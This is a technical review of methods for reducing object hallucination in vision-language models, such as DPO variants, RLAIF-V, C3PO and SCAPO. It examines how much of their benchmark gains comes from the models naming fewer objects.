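*Beyond Saying Less*, from September 2026, compares DPO, mDPO, SymMPO and OPA-DPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All four train on fixed preference pairs. The pairs come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's own responses, and a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, labeled them.

The comparison scores captions by the harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage, 2ac/(a + c), where a is the share of mentioned objects that are really in the image and c is coverage. On AMBER, the untrained model has a = 95.1% and c = 64.0%, for a score of 76.5. The team scored captions of COCO photos once with the dataset's own labels and once with fuller labels covering 160 kinds of object. PhD is a separate set of yes-or-no questions, some with misleading text.

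| Training | AMBER captions | AMBER yes-or-no accuracy | COCO captions, original labels | COCO captions, fuller labels | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 83.9 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 71.8 | 74.8 | 70.0 | 61.0 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 82.9 | 74.2 | 66.5 | 70.3 |
| SymMPO | 75.5 | 85.4 | 74.2 | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 85.4 | 72.2 | 53.9 | 67.3 |

None of the four methods raised both AMBER scores. Only ordinary DPO improved the AMBER captions, and it lost 12 points on the yes-or-no questions. Its score on the PhD questions with specious context also fell, from 68.2 to 52.9. The DPO-trained model may have started answering "no" too readily, as Qwen2.5-VL-3B apparently did, but the paper doesn't report how often each model answered "yes".

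The caption gains are small partly because of how the score is calculated. Qwen2.5-VL-7B makes so few object errors on AMBER that removing all of them at the same coverage would raise its score only from 76.5 to about 78. A large gain requires naming more objects, which most of these methods do not train for. OPA-DPO's score of 67.8 implies that coverage fell from 64% to about 51–53%, unless the model also made more errors. On LLaVA-1.5, OPA-DPO lowered coverage by only about four points.

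These results come from a team testing a rival method, SCAPO, which uses reinforcement learning and had the best AMBER scores. The paper lists training settings for SCAPO and the other reinforcement learning methods, but not for the four methods in the table. The training data also differ from what the methods' inventors used. OPA-DPO originally used corrections from GPT-4V, and SymMPO used responses written by DeepSeek-V3. Versions tuned by their inventors might do better.

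Changing the prompting helped more on AMBER's yes-or-no questions than any of the four methods did. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 86.9% when it first described the image and then answered with that description in the prompt. The team also ran SCAPO on the newer Qwen3-VL, but not the methods that train on fixed pairs.

### Hallucination training in released models

OpenBMB designs MiniCPM-V, a family of small open models, to run on devices such as phones. The developers use RLAIF-V, which ranks a model's own responses by checking their claims. Yu led the work on both RLAIF-V and MiniCPM-V 4.5, so its use in MiniCPM-V is not an independent test of the method.

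The clearest measurement comes from *MiniCPM-V* (2024), which compares MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 with and without the RLAIF-V stage. The 8.5-billion-parameter model answered each prompt ten times, LLaVA-NeXT-34B checked the claims, and DPO trained the model on 6,000 pairs from 3,000 images. The share of Object HalBench responses with a wrong object fell from 13.1% to 10.3%, and the share of mentioned objects that were wrong fell from 6.4% to 5.0%. (The paper prints the complements of these figures.)

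MiniCPM's errors fell by about a fifth, or eight responses out of 300. With the same labeler, RLAIF-V had removed four-fifths of LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors. The two models ended at almost the same error rate, but MiniCPM started much closer to it. Its smaller gain may also reflect the amount of training, since LLaVA-1.5 went through four rounds.

The RLAIF-V stage changed MiniCPM's general abilities little. The model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 64.5 to 65.1, while its score on MME, one of the 11, fell from 2,040 to 2,025.

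MiniCPM-V 4.5 keeps the RLAIF-V stage and extends it to video, where Yu and colleagues consider hallucination especially common. The developers first trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then with DPO on pairs ranked by claim checks. According to the supplement to the conference version, *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2026), the DPO stage ran for 400 steps of 256 pairs each, with β = 0.1. That is about 102,000 pairs if none repeat, many times the number used in 2024. The developers also used claim checks earlier in training to filter examples of long reasoning.

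Yu and colleagues compared the finished model with other open models. In the table, the Object HalBench figure is the share of responses with a wrong object, and higher HallusionBench scores are better.

| Model | Size | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 8B | 9.3% | 19.4% | 61.2 |
| InternVL3 | 8B | 11.3% | 24.3% | 49.9 |
| GLM-4.1V | 9B | 12.3% | 22.9% | 63.2 |
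| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B | 13.7% | 31.6% | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72B | 17.0% | 38.2% | 54.6 |

Yu and colleagues credit RLAIF-V for MiniCPM-V 4.5's low hallucination rates on Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench. This comparison isn't enough to confirm that, because the models also differ in data, design and how they answered. On these tests, MiniCPM-V 4.5 wrote out its reasoning before answering, while the Qwen and InternVL models answered directly. MiniCPM-V 4.5 leads the next best model by about six responses on Object HalBench and three or four answers on MMHal-Bench.

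Scores from different teams also differ by more than that lead. The MiniCPM team measured a hallucination rate of 31.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMHal-Bench, whereas *Beyond Saying Less* reports 39.6% for the same model and test. In the MiniCPM team's measurements, the 72B version of Qwen2.5-VL hallucinated more than the 7B version on both tests, so a larger model is evidently not enough to remove these errors.

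OpenBMB has since released a successor, *MiniCPM-V 4.6* (2026). ByteDance also uses hallucination-targeted caption pairs in Seed1.5-VL, but they affect the vision-language model only through the reward model's scores.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Some newer models write a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two such models, R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka, did worse on the hallucination benchmark AMBER than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they were built on. The reasoning models also gave less attention to the image and more to the text.

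Fang and colleagues then compared the reasoning with the final captions. When the reasoning contained a hallucinated object, most captions did too; otherwise, the captions were almost always free of hallucinations. The researchers describe the link as causal, but a cluttered photo could cause errors in both, so the comparison does not show how much correcting the reasoning would help.

The C3PO training method has two stages. In the first, the model writes reasoning and answers for images, and a text-compression model called LLMLingua-2 scores the tokens in the reasoning by importance. The procedure deletes the lowest-scoring 10% and trains the model to imitate the shortened reasoning followed by its original answer. The aim is to remove filler that takes the model's attention away from the image.

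This stage has no direct way to remove errors. LLMLingua-2 uses only the text, so it would probably keep "two" and "dog" in the reasoning about the bicycle photo and delete connecting words. Fang and colleagues justify the deletion with a proof that it improves the balance between discarding information about the input and keeping information about the correct answer. The proof assumes that the deleted tokens add no information about the correct answer beyond what the remaining tokens provide, which is close to what it needs to establish.

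The second stage uses preference pairs. For each question, Qwen3-VL-30B makes minimal corrections to the model's reasoning, with the image and a reference answer as guides. The corrected reasoning, shortened as before, and the reference answer form the preferred response. The model from the first stage writes three rejected responses:

- an ordinary response to the original image;
- a response to a copy of the image with 30% randomly masked;
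- a response to the original image with an instruction to invent plausible details and ignore the image when necessary.

In the bicycle photo, the mask might hide the parked car. The model could then reason that streets usually have several parked cars and answer "two". But if the mask covers only sky, the answer may still be right, as with P²-DPO's noisy photos.

The loss includes one DPO term for the reasoning alone and another for the reasoning and answer together, along with anchors like the one in mDPO. Fang and colleagues trained five 7B reasoning models on 20,000 examples from RLAIF-V's data. They also adapted RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO to the same models. The table gives the share of captions that include a wrong object, measured on 300 COCO images.

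| Model | Before | RLAIF-V | OPA-DPO | C3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7% | 39.7% | 41.7% | 35.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| MM-R1 | 37.0% | 38.7% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| ThinkLite | 41.7% | 40.3% | 40.0% | 38.0% |

C3PO improved all five models, but only by 5 to 16 captions out of 300. RLAIF-V made two of the models slightly worse, and OPA-DPO made one worse. The models had room for larger gains, since all five started with wrong objects in more than a third of their captions. The large reductions on LLaVA-1.5 did not carry over to these reasoning models, at least in the versions that Fang and colleagues built.

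C3PO's gains on AMBER's yes-or-no questions were also small, from 0.4 to 1.7 points of accuracy. On Orsta-R1, removing the deliberately induced hallucinations (the masked-image and misleading-instruction responses) raised the caption error rate from 35.3% to 37.0%, a difference of about five captions. Shortening the reasoning without preference training raised R1-Onevision's error rate to 40.0% and lowered the other four models' rates by 0.4 to 3.3 points. Fang and colleagues chose the weight of one loss term separately for each model, using two of the benchmarks they report, which may slightly inflate the results.

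The trained models generally wrote longer descriptions, so brevity does not explain the improvement. However, Fang and colleagues did not report coverage, and longer text can still name fewer objects. They also note that Qwen3-VL fails to correct some faulty reasoning, which limits the quality of the preferred responses.

In developing MiniCPM-V, Yu and colleagues found that a reward model trained on human preferences was unreliable at scoring long chains of reasoning, and that using it on them made training unstable. They therefore had it score only the final answer. This avoids penalizing sound reasoning, but the reward does not directly discourage hallucinations in the reasoning itself.

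### Errors and images with little evidence

Most of the evidence on newer models concerns hallucinated objects. The caption scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the CHAIR results for reasoning models don't measure errors in color, count or position. Fang and colleagues also had a small version of GPT-4o compare descriptions with detailed human annotations, which covers more kinds of error. C3PO lowered the share of hallucinated sentences by 1.9 to 4.3 percentage points, but that measure combines all kinds of error.

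Training data are just as uneven. Of the edited images that Deng and colleagues made, 10,632 changed an attribute and 7,993 changed the presence of an object, but only about 4% changed a relation. There is no separate category for wrong numbers.

A large drop in object errors does not guarantee better results on other visual tasks. Nam and Jeong found that LLaVA-1.5-7B made far fewer object errors after RLAIF-V, but its accuracy on CV-Bench, which tests skills such as counting and judging positions, fell from 61.9% to 42.4%. Some of this drop may come from answers in the wrong format. OPA-DPO matched RLAIF-V on object errors but lost only 2.4 points on CV-Bench.

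Most of the tests also use everyday photographs, including COCO, Visual Genome and AMBER, so low error rates on them are weak evidence of accuracy on medical scans, diagrams or screenshots. HallusionBench includes charts, maps and optical illusions, and it was the only hallucination test where MiniCPM-V 4.5 did not come first. One part of the PhD benchmark uses generated images that contradict common sense. All four methods that train on fixed pairs raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on that part, from 59.5 to between 67.4 and 73.3, which is some evidence that preference training can reduce guessing based on what is usual.

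Models can also invent words when they cannot read the text in a document. Yu and colleagues warn that training a model to transcribe illegible text teaches it to hallucinate. In pretraining, they blur or hide parts of documents by varying amounts, so that the model learns to read legible text and infer the rest from context. A model trained this way scored 617 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, compared with 576 for one trained on text extracted by a separate program. OCRBench does not test whether the model will admit that a word on a blurred receipt is unreadable, and practice at filling in hidden text could encourage it to guess.

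MiniCPM-V 4.5 is trained on preference pairs from videos, but its video results also lack a separate hallucination rate. Yu and colleagues report only scores for general video understanding.

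## How much of the gain comes from naming fewer objects

A model can hallucinate less simply by naming fewer objects. In a November 2026 study, Lee measured how much of the improvement from preference training could come from this. The study covers four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which other teams trained with RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO.

### Lower hallucination and lower coverage

Each model described the same 500 COCO photos. The table gives an object-level hallucination rate, which counts every mention of an object, and a second rate, which counts each kind of object once per caption. The second rate matters because 57% to 65% of mentions repeat an object already named in the caption.

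| Model | Object-level rate | Wrong kinds of object | Coverage | F1 | Kinds named per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained | 14.4% | 26.4% | 80.5% | 76.9 | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 7.4% | 68.4% | 78.7 | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 7.3% | 65.1% | 76.5 | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 11.4% | 66.0% | 75.7 | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 21.5% | 76.2% | 77.3 | 2.8 | 84 |

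All four versions hallucinated less and covered fewer objects, although their captions stayed long. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the untrained model's but named a third fewer kinds of object.

F1 combines coverage with precision, which here is the share of named kinds of object that are in the photo. RLAIF-V raised precision from 73.6% to 92.6%, but coverage fell by 12 points, so F1 rose by only 1.8 points. Lee's 95% interval for that rise, estimated by resampling the photos, runs from −0.01 to 4.0. None of the four versions improved F1 significantly. On another 500 COCO photos, RLAIF-V's F1 rose by only 0.5 points, and CSR's fell significantly, by 2.0 points.

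### Stopping the untrained model early

F1 fixes the relative weight of precision and coverage, and a different weighting could favor a different model. Lee avoids choosing a weighting by comparing models at the same coverage, making the untrained model stop sooner until it covers as little as the trained one.

A language model ends a response by choosing an end-of-text token, which it scores alongside all other tokens at every step. Adding a constant to that token's score makes the model stop earlier and changes nothing else. Suppose the untrained model describes the bicycle photo as "A man rides a bicycle past one parked car. A dog runs beside him." After the first sentence, the log-probability of stopping might be −2.5 and that of the most likely next word −0.3. Adding 2 raises the score for stopping to −0.5, still below −0.3, so the model continues. Adding 3 raises it to 0.5, so the caption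 ends before mentioning the dog.

All the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, so the shorter caption is the original cut off early. A single run of the untrained model therefore gives its captions for every positive constant.

The comparison then has three steps:

1. Split the photos at random into two halves. On one half, find the constant that brings the untrained model's coverage closest to the trained model's.
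2. On the other half, apply that constant and compare the two models' object-level rates.
3. Swap the halves, repeat the procedure for five random splits, and pool the results.

Choosing the constant on separate photos keeps it from fitting chance features of the photos used for the comparison.

Stopping the untrained model early enough to match RLAIF-V's coverage lowers its object-level rate from 14.4% to 7.7%. RLAIF-V's rate is 3.4%, so early stopping reproduces 61% of its 11-point gain, and 4.3 points remain. The table gives the same calculation for each version, and its last column shows the result of matching the trained model's word count instead of its coverage.

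| Version | Gain in object-level rate (points) | Gain left at equal coverage | Share reproduced by stopping | Same share, other 500 photos | Share reproduced at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.0 | 4.3 | 61% | 58% | 0% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.5 | 2.4 | 77% | 61% | 14% |
| CSR | 8.9 | 1.3 | 86% | 74% | 22% |
| HA-DPO | 2.3 | −1.5 | 164% | 74% | 24% |

For RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, early stopping reproduces between 58% and 86% of the gain across the two sets of photos. On the other 500 photos, the gain it does not reproduce is 5.0 points for RLAIF-V, 4.6 for CHAIR-DPO and 2.5 for CSR, all significant. HA-DPO's gain is too small to divide up reliably. The estimated share that early stopping reproduces is 164%, with an interval from −432% to 897%.

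The share of the gain that comes from naming fewer objects depends on the test. On AMBER, RLAIF-V's coverage fell by only 1.8 points, and stopping early reproduced 20% of its gain. Stopping early reproduced 64% of the gain for CHAIR-DPO and 103% for CSR.

### What the remaining gain consists of

At equal coverage, the trained versions' captions were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the untrained model's. RLAIF-V used 93 words to cover what the untrained model's shortened captions covered in 52.

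The extra words affect the object-level rate, because repeating a correct object adds to the total number of mentions. Multiplying each rate by mentions per caption removes this effect and gives the number of wrong mentions per caption. RLAIF-V made about 0.19 wrong mentions per caption, compared with 0.35 for the untrained model stopped at the same coverage. The corresponding figures were 0.23 and 0.26 for CHAIR-DPO, and 0.34 and 0.29 for CSR. By this count, only RLAIF-V had a clear advantage over early stopping.

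Asking the untrained model for a shorter caption can also work better than cutting its captions short. When Lee asked it to describe the photos "briefly", it wrote 74 words on average and covered 79.0% of the objects. Its object-level hallucination rate was 11.5%, compared with 13.2% for captions cut to the same coverage. That difference was significant on AMBER but not on the COCO photos. If a better prompt can beat cutting captions short, the gains that remain after matching coverage this way overstate what preference training adds.

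Another experiment supports the view that RLAIF-V learned something about images. Lee gave each trained version the untrained model's captions and measured the probability it assigned to each object word. Compared with the untrained model, RLAIF-V lowered the log-probability of real objects by 2.7 on average and that of invented objects by 6.9. This made real objects about 15 times less probable and invented ones about 1,000 times less probable. When an unrelated photo replaced the right one, the gap between the two drops shrank from 4.2 to 0.9, so most of it depended on the image. For the other three versions, the gap was at most 0.5 with the right photo and no larger than with the wrong one.

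These results come from one base model, one prompt and greedy decoding, and both sets of 500 photos come from COCO. They cover only whether objects are present. Newer models start with far fewer errors, so early stopping might reproduce a different share of their gains. Lee left out OPA-DPO and an early version of TPR because the study's code had not been checked against them.

POVID passed the checks but did not fit the pattern the study was designed to examine. Its coverage was 81.4%, slightly higher than the untrained model's, and its object-level hallucination rate was only 0.7 points lower. A wrong object appeared in 58.0% of its captions, compared with 47.2% of the untrained model's. The public version of POVID therefore does not seem to reduce hallucination by naming fewer objects, but it barely reduces it in this test.

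Lee makes no claim about how preference training works. Early stopping can produce most of the same improvement, but the trained models write long captions, which suggests that they did not learn to stop early.

### Why length is a weaker control

Earlier attempts at a fair comparison controlled for description length. Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* (2024), asked 12 vision-language models to describe 256 COCO photos, using 25 prompts. For every model, the prompts that produced longer descriptions also produced higher hallucination rates. The relation was nearly linear, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.99 for the object-level rate.

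Their method, LeHaCE, fits that line for each model and then compares models at a chosen length. InstructBLIP's object-level rate was 2.4% at 20 words, the lowest of the 12 models, but rose to 10.6% at 80 words. Gemini Pro Vision's went from 4.3% to 7.1%, so InstructBLIP would look better than Gemini on short captions but worse on long ones. LeHaCE also reports the slope, which is how quickly a model's hallucination rate rises with caption length. It needs about four or five prompts, since a line fitted to three was sometimes less stable than a simple average.

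Controlling for caption length is useful when longer captions name more objects, as they usually do across prompts, but preference training can break that link. RLAIF-V's captions are about as long as the untrained model's, so a comparison at equal length would show almost the whole gain without revealing the lost coverage. Lee matched length by stopping the untrained model early, so the study does not directly test LeHaCE on these models.

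### Training a model to stop sooner

Training can also target when a model stops writing. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) argue in *Less is More* that very detailed training captions teach a model to keep writing after it has described everything it can make out. They found that LLaVA-1.5-7B became more likely to stop when they added noise to the photo, and less likely when they added another photo or hid part of the text already written. They conclude that the model compares its text with the image before deciding whether to stop.

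Ordinary tuning weakens the model's signal to stop. Suppose a training caption continues with "The" after a full stop, and the model gives "The" a probability of 0.35 and the end-of-text token 0.30. The usual loss is −log 0.35, or 1.05, and reducing it lowers the probability of stopping. Yue and colleagues leave the end-of-text token out of the calculation at such positions. The probability of "The" becomes 0.35/0.70, or 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69, and the update no longer discourages stopping. They keep the usual loss where the caption ends.

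After one pass through LLaVA's tuning data with this loss, the average length of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions fell from 100.6 to 76.2. The share of captions with a wrong object fell from 50.0% to 36.8%, and coverage fell from 77.1% to 74.3%. The shorter captions left out 367 objects that the original captions had named, and 263 of these (72%) were hallucinations. Cutting off the end of every caption or adding a length penalty also reduced hallucination, but less effectively or with a greater loss of coverage. The new loss did not improve POPE scores, which is expected because POPE's questions have one-word answers.

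The same trade-off can occur without retraining. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri et al., 2026) tested six methods that change how a model generates its answers, and those with fewer hallucinations usually also had lower coverage.

### Objects that longer captions do not bring back

Preference-trained models recovered little of their lost object coverage when made to write longer captions, which suggests that stopping too soon was not the main reason they left objects out. Lee lengthened the captions by subtracting up to 10 from the end-of-text token's score. As long as fewer than 5% of captions reached the 512-token limit, RLAIF-V recovered 2% of its lost coverage on the COCO photos, CSR 4% and CHAIR-DPO 9%. CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 to 117 words, but the number of kinds of object they named rose only from 2.06 to 2.13. Between 94% and 96% of the added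 mentions repeated an object that the caption had already named. In one example, RLAIF-V added a closing sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a caption that already mentioned the people and the cake.

HA-DPO, which had lost less coverage, recovered 58% of it. On AMBER, the other three versions recovered between 8% and 24%.

The untrained model's captions of the same COCO photos named about half of the objects that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR missed, and Lee used these captions to restore some of the missing objects. Of the kinds of object that only the untrained model's captions mentioned, 38.5% to 41.8% were in the photo, compared with 73.1% of all the kinds it named. Preference training therefore removed mostly wrong objects, along with a substantial number of real ones.

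### Fewer "yes" answers

In yes-or-no tests, the equivalent of naming fewer objects is answering "no" more often. On POPE, RLAIF-V was less accurate than the untrained model by 5.6 points on questions about random objects, 4.9 points on common objects and 3.4 points on the adversarial questions. Half of the correct answers are "yes", but the untrained model answered "yes" only 41% to 44% of the time, and RLAIF-V 34% to 35%.

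To test whether this shift explained the lower accuracy, Lee added a constant to the untrained model's log-odds of "yes" over "no" until it said "yes" as often as each trained version. Its accuracy was then within 0.8 points of every trained version's on all three question sets, and it gave the same answer as the trained version to at least 94% of the questions. Preference training had evidently changed how readily the models said "yes" much more than how well they told present objects from absent ones.

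The accuracy and the share of "yes" answers together show how often each model confirmed present and absent objects. On the random questions, the untrained model correctly confirmed about 79% of the objects that were present, and RLAIF-V confirmed about 66%. The share of absent objects that the model wrongly confirmed fell from about 2% to below 1%. This improvement was too small to offset the loss on present objects, so accuracy fell overall. The same shift toward "no" can raise accuracy in a model that says "yes" too often, as it did when MiniGPT-4 was trained with HA-DPO.

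In their own tests, Yu and colleagues found that RLAIF-V raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions from 73.5% to 76.8%. Without knowing how often the model answered "yes", it is hard to tell whether the gain came from better recognition or from a change in caution that happened to suit the test.

### Helpfulness scores in the original papers

The teams that developed these methods argue that their models stayed as helpful as before. RLAIF-V raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MMStar, the test of general abilities, by 2.1 points. Lee measured a gain of 0.7 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.7, and found no significant difference on MMStar for any of the four versions. The two results are compatible, and neither is evidence that preference training damages general abilities.

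MMStar is a multiple-choice test, however, so a model cannot lose points on it by leaving an object out of a description. On RefoMB, which is closer to ordinary use, GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4V and judges which is better overall. Yu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's win rate on 99 questions rose from 16.2% to 22.5% after RLAIF-V training. The model that Yue and colleagues had trained to stop sooner also scored 16.2%. RLAIF-V thus seems to improve answers in a way that early stopping does not, although its lead is about six questions. The judge also considers accuracy, so an answer can win by making fewer mistakes even if it leaves more out.

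The evidence for RLHF-V, which trains on human corrections, is more mixed. Yu and colleagues reported that GPT-4's rating of how informative the answers were on MMHal-Bench rose from 33.4 to 40.0. Accuracy on VQAv2's short questions was 80.0% both with and without training on the corrections. But the model's LLaVA-Bench score for detailed descriptions, which is the score most likely to reflect missing objects, fell.

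### When an omission costs less than an error

Whether the reduction in invented objects justifies the lower coverage depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The COCO results imply that the untrained model invented about 0.85 kinds of object per caption and missed about 0.57 that were in the photo. RLAIF-V invented 0.16 and missed 0.93. It therefore made 0.69 fewer inventions and 0.36 more omissions per caption, which is a net improvement if an invented object does more than about half as much harm as a missing one. For CSR, the threshold is about three-quarters.

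F1 makes the gain look smaller because it counts correct mentions as well as errors. RLAIF-V made about 1.1 errors per caption, counting both omitted and invented objects, compared with about 1.4 for the untrained model.

Many uses favor the more cautious model. A shop that generates product descriptions from photos would usually rather omit a detail than list an accessory the buyer will not receive. A description in a report or database can spread an invented object to people who never see the photo, whereas someone who notices a missing detail can go back and check.

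Yu and colleagues say hallucination makes these models impractical for guiding people with impaired sight and for autonomous driving. Omitting an object can also be dangerous in both uses. A blind user may be confused by a mention of a dog that is not there, but may walk into a parked car that the model leaves out. The user could ask "Is there a car in front of me?", but RLAIF-V's POPE results suggest that the trained model would wrongly answer "no" more often than the untrained one.

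## Training for descriptions that are both accurate and complete

Preference training often makes descriptions less complete. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to prevent this by rewarding true details as well as penalizing false ones. Most of them use reinforcement learning, which also pushes models toward short answers.

### Why learning from fresh samples is not enough

Reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it has just written, so it targets the model's current mistakes. A common recent algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it, GRPO samples a group of responses to the same input and normalizes their rewards within the group:

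advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training raises the probability of every token in a response if the response's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A KL penalty limits drift from the starting model, as in PPO.

Suppose the reward is the fraction of named objects that are in the photo, and the photo shows a man, a bicycle and a parked car but no dog. "A man rides a bicycle past a parked car while a dog runs beside him" scores 0.75, and "A man rides a bicycle" scores 1. For a group of these two captions, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.125, so the normalized advantages are −1 and +1. The correct words "past a parked car" get the same −1 as the words about the dog, so the model learns to write the shorter caption.

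*Beyond Saying Less* gives this shared penalty and sparse labels as two reasons that reinforcement learning can teach a model to say less. If a caption correctly mentions a tree but the dataset has no label for trees, the mention earns no reward. In responses sampled from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an average of only 2.7 objects per response could be checked against COCO's labels. Every added detail therefore risks a penalty, while many correct details earn no reward.

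The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and two later variants, DAPO and Dr. GRPO. The table shows the combined accuracy and coverage score that the paper also used to compare methods trained on fixed pairs.

| Training | AMBER captions | COCO captions, original labels | COCO captions, fuller labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 65.1 | 47.4 |
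| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 |

Even if training had removed every wrong object, the AMBER scores would imply that coverage fell from 64% to about 54% with GRPO and about 44% with DAPO. In a separate test of long descriptions, the number of facts per description also fell, from 41.6 for the untrained model to 31.7 with GRPO and 24.3 with DAPO.

All three algorithms trained on a dense new set of object labels, so sparse labels cannot explain these losses. The choice of reward also matters. Rewarding whole responses only for a low hallucination rate cut that rate to 4%, but coverage collapsed. Rewarding them for the combined score increased coverage but also raised the hallucination rate to 17%.

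Rewarding correct answers to yes-or-no questions does not solve the problem either. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, using accuracy on POPE as the reward, and the model did worse on hallucination benchmarks than one trained with the paper's own version of DPO. The paper's explanation is that a reward for the final answer does not distinguish answers based on the image from lucky guesses.

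### Labels for presence and absence

The dense labels form a dataset called DOPA (Dense Object Presence and Absence), which marks each of 160 object labels as present or absent in each of 5,000 COCO training images. COCO's own annotations mostly record what is present, so a missing label can mean that the object is absent or that nobody recorded it.

The team took the vocabulary from objects that Qwen2.5-VL-7B often mentions, then added 894 alternative wordings. Qwen3.6-27B judged each of the 800,000 image-label pairs. For each label, people checked 30 random pairs, rewrote the instructions if they found errors, and repeated the process with new samples until they found no errors.

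The check is much better at catching false reports of an object than at catching missed ones. An average image contains 10.75 of the 160 objects, so the object would be absent in about 28 of 30 random combinations. Nearly half of the labels are present in fewer than 100 images, and for those labels a random sample of 30 would usually include no image with the object.

### A separate reward for each part of a response

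SCAPO (subsentence-level credit assignment for on-policy optimization) divides each response into subsentences and looks up the objects they name in DOPA. For one subsentence, let h be the number of absent objects it names, n the number of present objects named for the first time in the response, and k the number of present objects that the response has already named. The reward is

−a · min(h, 1), if h is above zero;

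−b, if the subsentence names no listed object;

c · min(n, 1) + d · min(k, 1), otherwise.

The team set a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 1 and d = 0. A subsentence with any invented object therefore gets −1, no matter how many real objects it also names. Otherwise, a subsentence gets +1 if it introduces a real object and 0 if it only repeats objects. The small penalty b discourages filler. Every token receives the reward of its own subsentence, without the group averaging used in GRPO.

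If the split in the bicycle caption falls before "while", the rewards are as follows.

| Subsentence | Objects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "A man rides a bicycle past two parked cars" | person, bicycle and car, all present and new | +1 |
| "while a dog runs beside him" | dog, absent | −1 |

Training no longer penalizes the correct words that come before the dog. But the first subsentence also contains an error, because there is only one car. DOPA records only whether cars are present, so training makes the word "two" more probable along with the rest. The cap on n also means that "A man rides a bicycle" would earn the same +1, so naming the car in the same subsentence doesn't raise the score.

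Training with DOPA also takes little compute, because a program looks up each object in a table and no judge model has to read the responses.

### What SCAPO improved

SCAPO raised the combined AMBER score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 76.5 to 82.8. The next table splits the score into its parts. Its last column, calculated from the other two, gives the number of invented objects per 100 objects in the answer key.

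| Test | Model | Mentioned objects that are wrong | Coverage | Invented objects per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | Untrained | 4.9% | 64.0% | 3.3 |
| AMBER | SCAPO | 4.8% | 73.2% | 3.7 |
| COCO, original labels | Untrained | 15.1% | 64.3% | 11.4 |
| COCO, original labels | SCAPO | 13.4% | 73.7% | 11.4 |
| COCO, fuller labels | Untrained | 11.8% | 50.5% | 6.8 |
| COCO, fuller labels | SCAPO | 9.4% | 69.6% | 7.2 |

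Nearly all of SCAPO's gain is in coverage, and the descriptions became more complete with little loss of accuracy. The share of mentioned objects that are wrong fell on both COCO measures and barely changed on AMBER, but the model also named more objects, so the number of invented objects per image stayed about the same or rose slightly.

On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 39.6% to 33.3%. This difference of six answers out of 96 is within the test's noise. Changing single parts of the reward moved the result by at most four answers. The largest change came from giving full reward for repeated objects, which raised the share to 37.5%.

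When SCAPO was trained on COCO's original labels instead of DOPA's dense labels, AMBER coverage rose only to 66.1%, compared with 73.2%, while the error rates were nearly the same (4.6% and 4.8%). On COCO's 80 object categories, however, the original labels gave higher coverage, 78.8% against 73.7%. The model learns to name what the label list contains, so a list without medical instruments, for example, would do little to improve descriptions of an operating room.

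SCAPO also had the highest accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, at 87.4%, but the comparison is uneven because the SCAPO model described the image before answering. That step alone raises the untrained model's accuracy from 83.9% to 86.9%. The main comparison lists the untrained model without the step, so training accounts for only half a point of SCAPO's 3.5-point lead over that model. The paper doesn't say that any of the other trained methods used the step. The same doubt applies to SCAPO's lead on the PhD questions, where there is no comparable result for the untrained model.

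The gains were smaller on Qwen3-VL. The combined AMBER score rose from 76.0 to 78.8, and the COCO score with fuller labels from 67.1 to 73.1.

### Separate rewards for accuracy and detail

Another option is to keep scoring whole responses but reward detail separately. *Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called FeedQuill. As in RLAIF-V, a language model splits sampled responses into claims for vision-language models to check. One reward model learns to give a higher score to the response with the larger share of correct claims. Another learns to give a higher score to the response with more claims, correct or not. PPO then trains the vision-language model on the sum of the two rewards.

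The results below are scores on DeCapBench, the team's own benchmark of 400 images with detailed human descriptions. Each score combines the accuracy of the claims with their coverage.

| Reward | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| Share of correct claims only | 25.2 | 26.2 |
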